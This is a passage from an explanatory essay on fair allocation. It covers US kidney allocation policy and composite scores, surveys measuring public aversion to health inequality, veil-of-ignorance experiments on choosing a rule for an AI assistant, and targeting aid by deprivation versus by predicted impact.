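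Suppose Leah is 28, has spent two years on dialysis and would gain 15 years from a transplant. Frank is 62, has spent 12 years on dialysis and would gain five. For one of the best kidneys, their scores would be:

Leah: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4

Frank: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4

Frank would need 42 years on dialysis to draw level with Leah. He would come first for the worst kidneys, by 12 to 2.

Critics objected that this would disadvantage older patients, who have fewer years to gain however ill they are, and people with diabetes, who tend to die sooner. One could answer with Williams's fair innings argument, which treats people who have had fewer years of life as worse off. Leah has had 28 years and Frank 62, so on that view Leah is worse off and would also gain more, and helping the worse off doesn't conflict with maximizing years gained. But if hardship means years spent on dialysis, Frank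 is much worse off. The two sides disagreed about how to measure disadvantage at least as much as about how much weight the disadvantaged should get.

The committee abandoned the plan and in 2011 suggested offering most kidneys first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped that proposal too after federal officials warned that it could break the law against age discrimination.

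Germany and its partners in Eurotransplant, an organ-sharing network, instead have a senior programme that reserves kidneys from donors aged 65 or over for recipients in the same age group. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* tests what would happen without the programme. In the simulation, younger adults' disadvantage in waiting time shrinks and overall survival rises slightly, but older patients find it harder to get a transplant.

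### The 2014 compromise

The system that OPTN introduced in December 2014 uses candidates' expected survival only when allocating the best kidneys. It relies on two scores from 0 to 100%, where lower is better. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) compares a kidney's expected quality with that of other donated kidneys. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score (EPTS) ranks adult candidates by how long they are likely to live after a transplant, using only their age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. After a year on dialysis, a 25-year-old with diabetes scores about the same as a 50-year-old without it.

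Under *longevity matching*, candidates in the top 20% for expected survival get priority for kidneys in the top 20% for quality. Age still matters, but only as one of four factors and mostly for that fifth of kidneys. For most of the rest, waiting time plays a large part in deciding who gets priority, and it now counts from the first day of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later.

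The 2014 rules also gave far more priority to people who are hard to match. Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave a person with antibodies against other people's tissue. A score called CPRA estimates the share of donors these antibodies rule out, so somebody at 99.9% can accept a kidney from about one donor in a thousand. Temple gives the maximum bonus as 202.10 points, which equals about 202 years of waiting at one point per year.

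Giving hard-to-match patients such high priority delays other patients less than it seems to. A patient who can accept only one kidney in a thousand may never get another chance, while the next person in line can probably take one of the next few. This reasoning doesn't depend on who is sickest or who would gain the most years, the two things recorded in the table of Ana, Ben and Cal.

Israni, Salkowski and colleagues (2014), in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States and Possible Effect on Patient Outcomes*, forecast that the median recipient would gain 7% more years of life. Massie, Luo and colleagues (2016) then measured the first nine months in *Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System*:

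| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients with a CPRA of 100% | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Recipients over 30 years older than their donor | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Kidneys from outside the region | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| Recipients whose kidney was slow to start working | 24.8% | 29.9% |

The overall transplant rate hardly changed, so the new rules mostly shifted transplants from some patients to others. The rate rose by 47% for candidates aged 18 to 40, by 19% for Black candidates and by 13% for Hispanic candidates. It fell by 7% for those aged 51 to 60 and by 10% for those over 70. Hard-to-match patients' share of transplants jumped, partly because of a backlog, and later fell. Sending more kidneys long distances to reach these patients may help explain why more kidneys were slow to start working.

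*Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation* reports that longevity matching worked as intended, giving the favoured candidates better kidneys sooner. But many of the best kidneys go to patients who are also receiving another organ, such as a liver or heart. Except in kidney-pancreas transplants, these kidneys do less well than they would in somebody who needed only a kidney. Even a careful rule for ranking kidney-only patients can't prevent that loss, because these kidneys are never offered to them.

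### The composite allocation score

The 2014 system sorts candidates into classes and uses points only within each class. A candidate who barely qualifies for a higher class ranks ahead of everyone in the class below, however long those candidates have waited. In 2018 OPTN began replacing such classes for every organ with a *composite allocation score*, a single total of weighted points. Lungs switched in 2023, and the weights have been controversial.

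For kidneys, the committee chose ten attributes. Each has a rating scale, normally from 0 to 1, and a weight:

score = 100 × (weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + … + weight₁₀ × rating₁₀)

Some ratings are all or nothing, such as those for being a child or having once donated an organ. The rating for waiting time rises steadily, reaching 1 at ten years, and keeps rising after that. The distance rating is full up to 50 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, then falls to 0.85 at 250 miles and 0.25 at 500.

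Temple publishes four draft sets of weights. Policy A2 keeps kidneys from travelling further than they do now, while Policy D2 allows 25% more travel. Suppose Leah and Frank are both compatible with a kidney in the top 20%. Leah's hospital is 50 nautical miles away and Frank's is 250. Leah has two DR mismatches with the donor, and Frank has one, which earns 70% of the matching points. Leah has waited two years and Frank has waited 12. They have the same blood type and no other special priority.

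| | Full points, A2 | Leah | Frank | Full points, D2 | Leah | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity matching | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.20 | 0 |
| Waiting time | 3.9 | 0.78 | 4.68 | 5.1 | 1.02 | 6.12 |
| Tissue match (DR) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Distance | 7.9 | 7.90 | 6.72 | 5.9 | 5.90 | 5.02 |
| Total | | 14.18 | 12.10 | | 11.12 | 13.24 |

Leah gets the kidney under A2 and Frank gets it under D2, although no weight differs by more than two percentage points between the two. If the kidney were outside the top 20%, Leah would lose her longevity points and Frank would get it under both.

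The weights are easier to judge when converted to years of waiting. Under A2, each year of waiting is worth 0.39 points, so being in the top fifth for expected survival is worth 14 years of waiting, compared with eight under D2. Living near a hospital 50 miles from the donor instead of 500 is worth 15 years under A2 and nearly nine under D2. Many people who would accept a weight of "7.9% for distance" might object if told that distance could count as much as 15 years of waiting.

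The effect of a weight also depends on its rating scale. If waiting time reached its full rating at five years instead of ten, each year would count twice as much with the same weight. The largest weight, 40% for hard-to-match patients, affects few decisions because most candidates get none of those points and those who get all of them are rarely compatible with the donor.

The composite score was supposed to remove sharp boundaries, but the committee kept the 20% cut-off for longevity matching after trying a smoother scale. In simulations, the smoother scale lowered transplant rates for people aged 35 to 50 and increased kidney failure among older recipients, and public comments were divided. Under A2, a candidate whose EPTS score rises from 20% to 21% loses priority equivalent to 14 years of waiting, a jump like those at NICE's severity cut-offs.

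### Searching 50,000 policies

Committees used to choose weights, send them away for simulation and wait for the results. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, 2025) cut the time needed to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, without changing the underlying model. They ran 50,000 simulations of different policies. Run one at a time, these would take at least 34 years on the old program and about nine days on the new one.

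With that many results, a committee can see which policies to rule out. A chart can show each policy as a dot, placed by how far kidneys travel and how unequal transplant rates are between regions. Many dots do worse on both counts than some other dot, so nobody has a reason to choose those policies. The remaining dots form a curve called the *efficient frontier*, where doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes an earlier method for exploring this curve. Pivo and colleagues built the kidney committee a website where its members could examine results and run the optimisation themselves.

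The real problem had many more than two goals. The committee wanted fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer kidneys failing within a year, and smaller gaps in transplant rates by blood type, region, race and sex. It also set limits. Children and the patients who are hardest to match, for example, had to get at least as many transplants as they do now. The four policies on offer differ in two of these limits:

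| Policy | Median travel distance, at most | Transplants for the top 20% by expected survival, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Same as now | Same as now |
| B2 | 110% of now | Same as now |
| C2 | 110% of now | 97% of now |
| D2 | 125% of now | 97% of now |

From A2 to D2, the weight for waiting time rises from 3.9% to 5.1% and the weight for tissue matching triples, while distance and longevity matching lose weight. The committee could therefore see what it would have to give up in travel and longevity matching to advance its other goals. Six of the ten weights, which make up about 82% of the total, are the same in all four policies.

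Choosing weights this way is more practical than asking someone to name a value for Atkinson's ε. Committee members still have to decide whether to accept, for example, 3% fewer transplants for one group, but a computer can then calculate the weights that follow from their decision.

They also have to trust the simulator. When Temple wrote, its developers had tested nine versions that included hospitals' decisions to accept or refuse a kidney. The best one slightly underestimated how many kidneys go unused, and none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice. Hospitals may also change their behaviour when the rules change. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that better prediction alone cannot solve this, because hospitals, procurement organisations and patients all respond strategically. For example,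 after a 2018 rule gave heart candidates on certain pumps higher priority, doctors used those pumps much more often.

### Skipped patients and the pause

No kidney has yet gone to a patient under any of these weights. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, announced a pause on all new policy work on composite scores. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) attributes the pause to *allocation out of sequence*, in which an organ goes to someone lower on the list while the people above never get a proper offer. HRSA wanted OPTN to address known problems in the existing rules before writing new ones.

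Procurement staff often have a good motive for skipping patients. More than a quarter of the kidneys recovered from donors go unused, and a kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another turns it down. Staff who fear losing it may go straight to a hospital that will probably accept it. But the patients they skip usually don't know, and the practice has become common. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* argues that breaking a policy one-fifth of the time undermines its legitimacy. Fine adjustments to the ranking also seem rather pointless when staff depart from it that often.

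Temple describes a possible remedy in which several hospitals would get an offer of a hard-to-place kidney at the same time and have 90 minutes to name up to three patients each. The kidney would then go to whichever named patient stood highest on the original list. Candidates with the strongest claims, including past donors and urgent cases, would get ordinary offers first. This would save time without letting staff choose the recipient, but it would make many hospitals assess kidneys they won't get, since some areas have more than 40 transplant programmes within 250 nautical miles.

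HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that a working group had delivered three draft proposals by January 2026, including a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys. HRSA, its lawyers and OPTN's board were reviewing them before public comment. The pause was to last until the problem was corrected, with no date for resuming. Meanwhile, kidneys are still allocated by the classes and points of the 2014 system, with some later changes such as new distance limits.

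### Giving back lost waiting time

Even good weights give unfair results when they are applied to biased measurements. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For decades the usual equations included an adjustment for race, which raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 to 18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. The adjustment came from studies in the 1990s, in which researchers attributed Black participants' higher creatinine to greater muscle mass.

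A patient who isn't on dialysis starts to build up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the race adjustment, the adjustment could raise it to about 21, and the patient's waiting time would not start. It could then take years for the patient to become ill enough to qualify.

OPTN required race-free equations from 2022. In January 2023 it also told hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under those equations and restore their lost waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years each, and 51,061 years in total. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The change among all other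 candidates was 0.6 per 1,000, too small to distinguish from chance. Rates then declined slowly and equally in both groups.

The chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the correction had not taken transplants away from other people. With a fixed number of kidneys, though, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else, who were more than twice as numerous. The study found no such drop, perhaps because the supply of kidneys was growing. Even so, moving one person up a ranking always moves someone else down. A better defence of the correction is that the people who moved down had held places they would not have had if the test had been fair.

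All 230 active kidney programmes attested that they had checked their lists, and OPTN (2024) counted 2,709 candidates with restored waiting time who had already received a kidney from a deceased donor. But restoring time depended on old records, and the share of candidates who got time back varied between hospitals. A researcher at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, suggests that some hospitals may have been better at finding old laboratory results. The policy also could not help people who never got onto a list.

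### Most referred patients never reach the list

*Barriers to Kidney Transplantation in US* (Donnelly, Patel and colleagues, 2026) followed 720,348 adults whose doctors referred them for a kidney transplant between 2014 and 2025. Of every 100 people referred, 48 started the medical evaluation, 19 completed it and joined the waiting list, and 10 got a kidney, though some of the most recent referrals may still get further. The allocation rules apply only to people who reach the waiting list.

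The transplant evaluation can require months of blood tests, scans and cancer screening, often for patients already on dialysis several days a week. NYU Langone Health's *Reducing Barriers in the Evaluation Process May Improve Access to Lifesaving Procedures* reports that older people, poorer people and those whose first language was Spanish were especially unlikely to complete it. People with severe obesity were 30% less likely to start the evaluation, and people who had never married were 6% less likely, possibly because they had nobody to drive them to appointments.

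Some of these losses are justified, because a transplant is too dangerous for some patients and others don't want one. Among the hospitals that recorded why people never started, 18% of removals were for failing to meet the medical criteria and 13% were the patient's own decision. But in 12% of cases the hospital couldn't reach the patient, and in 7% the obstacle was money or insurance. Poor health doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. The American Society of Nephrology (ASN, 2025) cites a study in which fewer than half of dialysis patients under 40 with no other major illness joined a waiting list within five years.

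Helping more people through the evaluation would lengthen the waiting list without by itself adding kidneys, so some people already on the list would lose out to newcomers. But the newcomers would include many of the poorer patients the equity rules were meant to help, and changing the weights cannot help those patients until they are on the list.

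## How much extra weight do people want the worst-off to have?

In several surveys, the typical respondent wanted a year of healthy life for the poorest fifth of the population to count six or seven times as much as a year for the richest fifth. When researchers asked about severe illness instead of poverty, the typical weight was below two. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Researchers have also asked people, in one set of experiments, to choose a rule for an AI assistant.

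### A choice between two programmes

Shimamoto and colleagues surveyed 965 American adults online in 2023. They told them that the poorest fifth of Americans could expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72, then asked which of two government programmes they preferred. One question offered these gains in healthy years:

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 3 | 7 | 10 |
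| Programme B | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Someone who picks B gives up four years for the richest fifth so that the poorest fifth can have one more.

Health economists call this method a *benefit trade-off*. Respondents compare programmes A and B in seven questions. A stays the same, while the gain to the poorest fifth under B falls one year at a time, from eight years to two. Respondents can also answer that the programmes are equally good. The point where a person switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up to narrow the gap.

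The median respondent still chose B when it gave the poorest fifth four years, but chose A when B gave them three. The researchers assumed that this person would find the programmes equally good at 3.5 years, which would leave the poorest and richest fifths at these levels:

A: 61 and 79 healthy years

B: 61.5 and 75 healthy years

Atkinson's formula rates these outcomes as equal when ε is about 9.1, which gives the poorest fifth the weight of 7.2.

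A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer without the formula. When we move from A to B, the richest fifth lose four years and the poorest fifth gain half a year, so a year for the poorest must count about eight times as much as a year for the richest.

That half-year is an assumption. The median respondent's answers only show that the balance lies between three and four years. The weight would be 3.8 at four years and infinite at three, because gains to the richest fifth would then count for nothing. So the answers support a weight of at least about four much more strongly than a weight of exactly seven.

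### Few people are near the middle

Only 440 of the 965 Americans gave answers that the researchers could use, and only 35 of those 440 switched at the median point. Most of the others held much more extreme views. The same method had already produced results in England, where Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, developed this version of the questionnaire, and in Japan:

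| | US | England | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 440 | 244 | 473 |
| Favour the rich | 32.7% | 15.6% | 21.1% |
| Weigh total health against the gap | 20.7% | 51.0% | 35.7% |
| Strict egalitarians | 40.9% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Median ε | 9.1 | 10.95 | 13.9 |

*Strict egalitarians* chose B even when it gave the poorest fifth no more than A did. In the US, 154 people went further and chose B in the last question, where it gave the poorest fifth two years instead of three and the richest fifth three years instead of seven. Both groups would be worse off, so these people chose the levelling down that Parfit thought so implausible. At the other extreme, 132 people chose A every time, even in the first question, where B offered a larger total and a smaller gap.

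Pure maximisers, who care only about the total, gave just 1.4% of the American answers. That figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted people as maximisers only if they answered "equally good" to the second question, in which both programmes add ten years in total. Somebody who cared only about the total but picked one of the programmes anyway would have been put in one of two neighbouring categories. Even if everybody in those two categories was really a maximiser, the share would be only 6%.

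The median therefore describes the opinion of few respondents. If an operator adopted a weight of seven as the American public's view, about 47% of these respondents would find it too high and about 45% would find it too low.

### The discarded answers

Shimamoto and colleagues discarded the answers of 525 people, mostly for switching back and forth, switching in the wrong direction, or saying "equally good" too often. This filter removes almost everybody who clicks at random, but it keeps anybody who presses the same button all seven times, as 286 of the 440 remaining people did. Some of them surely held strong views, but the researchers acknowledge that others may have wanted to finish quickly.

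Even if all 286 are dropped, the median of the remaining 154 falls at the same switching point. But people who took longer over the questionnaire wanted less extra weight. The median weight was 3.8 among those who spent at least ten minutes on it, not counting an explanatory video, and 2.6 among the 104 who spent at least fifteen. Perhaps careful thought makes people more moderate, though slow respondents may differ from fast ones in other ways.

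Nobody knows what the 525 people would have said if they had understood the task. If they had all been pure maximisers, the median weight for the whole sample would have been 1. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the median depends on people whose views the researchers could not use.

A second American survey, *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), tried to solve the problem by first requiring participants to read a bar graph correctly and pass two practice questions. Of the 2,064 people who completed the survey, 1,290 (about 63%) gave usable answers, compared with 33% in the pilot, as reported in *Adapting a Benefit Trade-Off Instrument to Measure Health Inequality Aversion* (Ricci, Kowal and colleagues).

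The median weight was 6.7, close to the first survey's 7.2. But only 9% favoured the better-off group, compared with 33% in the first survey, and 88% would give up some total health to narrow the gap, compared with 66%. Much of the apparent support for the rich may therefore have come from confusion or haste. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because Slejko and colleagues described the worse-off group by several kinds of social disadvantage, not just income. Thousands of people also dropped out or failed the tests, so the remaining sample was unusually patient, as well as older and better educated than the population.

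Most people who understand the question seem to want some extra weight for the worse-off, but how much they want is much less certain.

### The same answer can give different epsilons

The median respondent switched at the same point in both American surveys and the English one. The three values of ε still differed (9.1, 12.1 and 10.95) because the questionnaires described different starting gaps between the groups (14, 10 and 12 years, respectively). The weights were much closer together, from 6.7 to 7.2.

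One explanation is that respondents compare the gains on offer and pay little attention to how well off each group already is. *Inequality Aversion in Health* (2025) tested this in Norway by giving the same people two sets of questions with different starting gaps. If Atkinson's formula described their views, each person's ε should have been about the same both times. It generally wasn't, and Kolm's formula fit their answers no better. The median ε in that survey was only 3.5.

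Such differences can change a decision. Robson and colleagues give the example of two ways to remind people about bowel cancer screening. Reminders for everyone would add 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while reminders aimed at poorer people would add 3,850 but narrow the gap in health. The targeted reminders are the better choice if ε is above 8. The English survey's ε is high enough to favour them, but the ε values from the Norwegian survey and the slower American respondents are not.

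The measure of health matters even more. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, compared the most and least deprived fifths of England on three measures. With ε set at 10, the weights are:

| Measure | Most deprived | Least deprived | Weight for the most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 66.4 | 77.6 | 4.79 |
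| Years without disability | 53.4 | 69.4 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.4 | 70.0 | 21.69 |

Every row uses the same people and the same ε. The last two measures class each year as good or bad and count a bad year as zero, as though living with a disability were no better than being dead. On the questionnaire that NICE uses, people with a disability score about 0.7 on average. Since poorer people spend more years in ill health, counting those years as zero exaggerates the gap, and raising the ratio to the power of 10 exaggerates it further. When Skarda and colleagues counted a year with a disability as 0.6 and a year without one as 0.95, most of the discrepancy disappeared.

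An advice service could make the same mistake by sorting its users into "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" and then applying an ε from a survey that measured something else.

### Labels make a large difference

The words "rich" and "poor" also affect people's answers. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 British studies in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*. Seven labelled the groups by social or economic position, and eight used neutral labels. In one neutral study, respondents gave people with shorter, less healthy lives a weight of 3.1 to 3.5. In another, respondents valued five extra years for somebody who would otherwise die at 60 only 1.37 times as much as for somebody who would otherwise die at 80.

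A likely reason is that poor people in these surveys have both worse health and less money, and respondents want to make up for both. If so, a weight of seven reflects concern about poverty as well as poor health. An operator that compares its users by how serious their present problem is, without knowing their incomes, would have little reason to use that weight.

One result in the review points the other way. Researchers in Leicester asked who should get priority for treatment of a disease, a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 or a rich person with a life expectancy of 85. Only 8% chose the poor person, and the other 92% wanted to give the two equal priority. People may support a national programme that favours poor areas but object when a doctor favours the poorer of two patients. An assistant choosing between Ana and Ben seems more like the doctor. The survey was small and done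 by post, so it would be worth repeating with an assistant's users.

How people want to divide help can also depend on the size of the benefit. In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, respondents preferred to concentrate health gains on a few people when the gain to each was very large. A single number for inequality aversion cannot represent that preference.

### Extra weight for severe illness

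In *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024) asked about severity as NICE defines it. They analysed 990 of the 997 responses they collected. Each respondent imagined having enough money to treat only one of two groups of 100 patients. Patients in one group would lose 20% of their future health to illness, and those in the other would lose more. Treatment would give every patient the same gain, equivalent to two QALYs.

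After each choice, the computer added patients to the group that the respondent had not chosen, until the respondent no longer minded which group got treatment. A respondent who thought that treating 150 mildly ill patients was as good as treating 100 severely ill ones gave the severely ill a weight of 1.5. Health economists call this method a *person trade-off*.

| Future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight for this proportional shortfall |
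|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

The public apparently wants extra weight both to start and to stop rising much earlier than NICE does. A minority who gave very high weights pulled up the means, so the medians are a better guide to typical opinion. Weights fall slightly at 95%, perhaps because people believe two QALYs would do little for somebody who has lost nearly everything.

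The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, commissioned and paid for the survey, and *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* (2024), a conference summary, lists two ABPI staff as authors. The survey reports some results that don't suit the industry, such as a median weight below NICE's for the most severe illness, so the funding is no reason to dismiss it. But the ABPI's *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* goes further than the survey does when it uses the results to argue that NICE may be undervaluing drugs for severe conditions, including terminal cancer.

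The comparison uses only proportional shortfall, while NICE uses whichever of its two measures gives the higher weight. The patients in the survey were 45 and, without their illness, could expect 30 more QALYs, which discounting reduces to roughly 18. If they lost 75% of those QALYs, spread evenly over their remaining years, their absolute shortfall would be about 14 QALYs, and NICE would already give them a weight of 1.2. Hayes and colleagues did not compare absolute shortfalls because they thought discounting would be too hard to explain to respondents.

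When the budget is fixed, the ratios between the weights also matter more than their level. In the survey, the weight for patients who lose 85% of their future health is only 12% higher than the weight for patients who lose half of it (1.75 against 1.56). NICE currently makes it 20% higher. If NICE adopted the public's weights without spending more overall, a drug for late-stage cancer patients who lose 85% of their future health could lose some of its advantage over drugs for moderately severe diseases.

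The weights also depend on the order of the questions. In early interviews, the questions went from mild to severe, and many people reached the highest permitted weight at moderate levels of illness. The researchers therefore started with the most severe group, which probably lowered the weights. In the sample, 61% had a higher education, compared with 34% of the population. Unlike the slower Americans, respondents who passed the comprehension checks gave slightly higher weights than the full sample.

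About 60% of the same respondents agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on severely ill patients, but 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible, whoever receives it. These opinions seem to conflict, and perhaps we should expect people who hold both to choose a weight of less than two. That weight is also close to the low end of earlier research. Hayes and colleagues cite a review in which the average weight was between two and three, although individual estimates ranged from below 1 to more than 100.

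The journal article of the same title (2026) keeps the main conclusion but calls for more research to confirm it, especially with older and younger patients. NICE plans no immediate change to its weights and is waiting for the larger survey it helped commission. Boujaoude, Devlin and colleagues (2026), who research inequality aversion, likewise think their methods need to improve before such estimates can routinely inform decisions.

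### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

All of these surveys are about health policy. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant in a game where four players harvest trees, each in their own field. Some fields have far more trees than others. The assistant can add to the players' harvests, and participants expected a larger harvest to earn them a larger cash bonus.

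The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, while others chose after they knew. The other three players were computer programs, but the researchers told participants this beforehand in only one of the five studies.

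The team recruited 2,508 people and analysed the 2,101 who had understood the instructions:

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Played in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | Rules called only "A" and "B" | No clear effect |

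The odds ratio compares people behind the veil with people who knew their field. If half of those who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

Choices to help the disadvantaged also lasted better when people made them behind the veil. After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose now. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited from it, moved to a good field where that rule would cost them money. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66% kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest and then moved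 to a poor field mostly abandoned their rule, whether or not they had chosen it behind the veil.

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil makes people reason about fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice predicted that choice far better than attitude to risk or politics did. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. The fourth study is also hard to reconcile with this account, because the veil still had an effect when there was nobody else to be fair to. Some participants may have been insuring themselves against getting a bad field, as Harsanyi would have expected.

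The fifth study suggests that wording matters a great deal. Participants saw charts of how many trees each player would get, but no descriptions of the rules, and the veil no longer had a statistically clear effect. With only 196 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the phrase "most disadvantaged" invites sympathy, so if an operator described rules in such terms and asked users to choose between them, the choices might reflect the wording as much as the rules.

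The experiments don't show how much extra weight people want the worst-off to have. Participants chose between only two rules, so someone who wanted to count the worst-off twice as much as others and someone who wanted to count only the worst-off might both have chosen to help the disadvantaged. The researchers also did not vary how many fewer trees the group would get under that rule, so there is no switching point from which to calculate an ε. They also left out a rule that many people might prefer. In earlier laboratory experiments, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then raising the total, which resembles the minimum standard that Frankfurt's view suggests for an assistant. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed rules, along with the rule that an assistant should spend equal time on everyone.

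Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can also lead people to favour total benefit over the worst-off. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine that they could turn out to be anyone affected by a decision. The dilemmas included whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and whether to give money to a more or a less effective charity. After this exercise, people were more likely to choose the larger total benefit. Not knowing their own position may make people's choices more impartial, but impartial people can still prefer either to maximise total benefit or to give priority to the worst-off.

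## How can a system tell who is worst off and who would gain most?

A system can often predict how badly somebody will fare without help from records of what happened to similar people. Predicting how much difference help would make is harder, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Many public programmes therefore rank people by predicted need and assume that those in most need will also gain most.

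Suppose a housing adviser has time to call two of these four tenants (the figures are invented):

| | Risk of eviction without a call | Risk with a call | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Priya | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Ravi | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Sue | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

Ranking tenants by risk gives the calls to Omar and Priya and prevents 0.35 evictions on average. Ranking them by the reduction in risk gives the calls to Priya and Ravi and prevents 0.55, but Omar will then almost certainly lose his home without having spoken to anyone. An equity weight would put Omar ahead of Ravi only if it were more than five. The adviser also needs both columns of risks to apply the weight, and most services have only the first.

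### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial in rural Kenya to estimate both deprivation and impact for the same households. The detailed figures here come from the 2022 working paper. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, about half of them in the chosen villages.

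The researchers had 16 simple facts about each household from before the payments, such as its size and whether it owned livestock. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used these facts to estimate how much each household would have per person without the money. A *causal forest* estimated how much each household would gain from the money. It divides households into groups in many ways and favors divisions where the money made a much larger difference in one group than in another. The researchers split the households into five parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other four, so that no model made predictions for households it was trained on. They repeated the procedure 150 times.

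They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted level and the half with the largest predicted gain. Levels are in dollars per person, and gains are in dollars per household:

| | Level without the money: poorest half | Level without the money: high-gain half | Gain: poorest half | Gain: high-gain half | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 | 26% |
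| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 | 26% |
| Income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 | 45% |

For consumption and assets, only 26% of the households in the poorest half were also in the half that gained most, compared with about 50% if the halves had been chosen at random. A charity that picked the poorest half would therefore miss most of the households with the largest gains.

Larger households tended to be better off per person and to gain more, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Elderly people and widows were often among the poorest. The households that gained most were more likely to have applied for a loan, which suggests that some had plans they could not previously afford.

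The differences in gain are less certain than the differences in poverty. A test rejected the hypothesis that all households gained equally for consumption, but not for assets or income. Even for consumption, the researchers' preferred range for the difference runs from 268 dollars in favour of the high-gain half to 31 dollars in favour of the poorest half.

To find out when helping only the poorest half would be best, Haushofer and colleagues modelled a planner who gives extra weight to worse-off people. Their formula produces the same weights as Kolm's, with α in place of *a*. Helping only the poorest half became best when α reached about 0.010 to 0.012. A person that averse to risk would swap an even chance of $0 or $100 for a certain $36 to $38. Laboratory estimates from Nairobi put people's actual α at about 0.001. In the published article, they conclude that helping only the poorest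 is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

The averages in the table cast some doubt on that conclusion. Under Atkinson's formula, the poorest half's lower consumption would make up for its smaller gain once ε passed about 0.83, and the threshold would be even lower for assets and income. The researchers' method is better in principle, because it adds up benefits household by household, and the high-gain half includes some very poor households that the averages hide. But when two reasonable calculations differ this much, an operator should be slow to conclude that poverty hardly matters.

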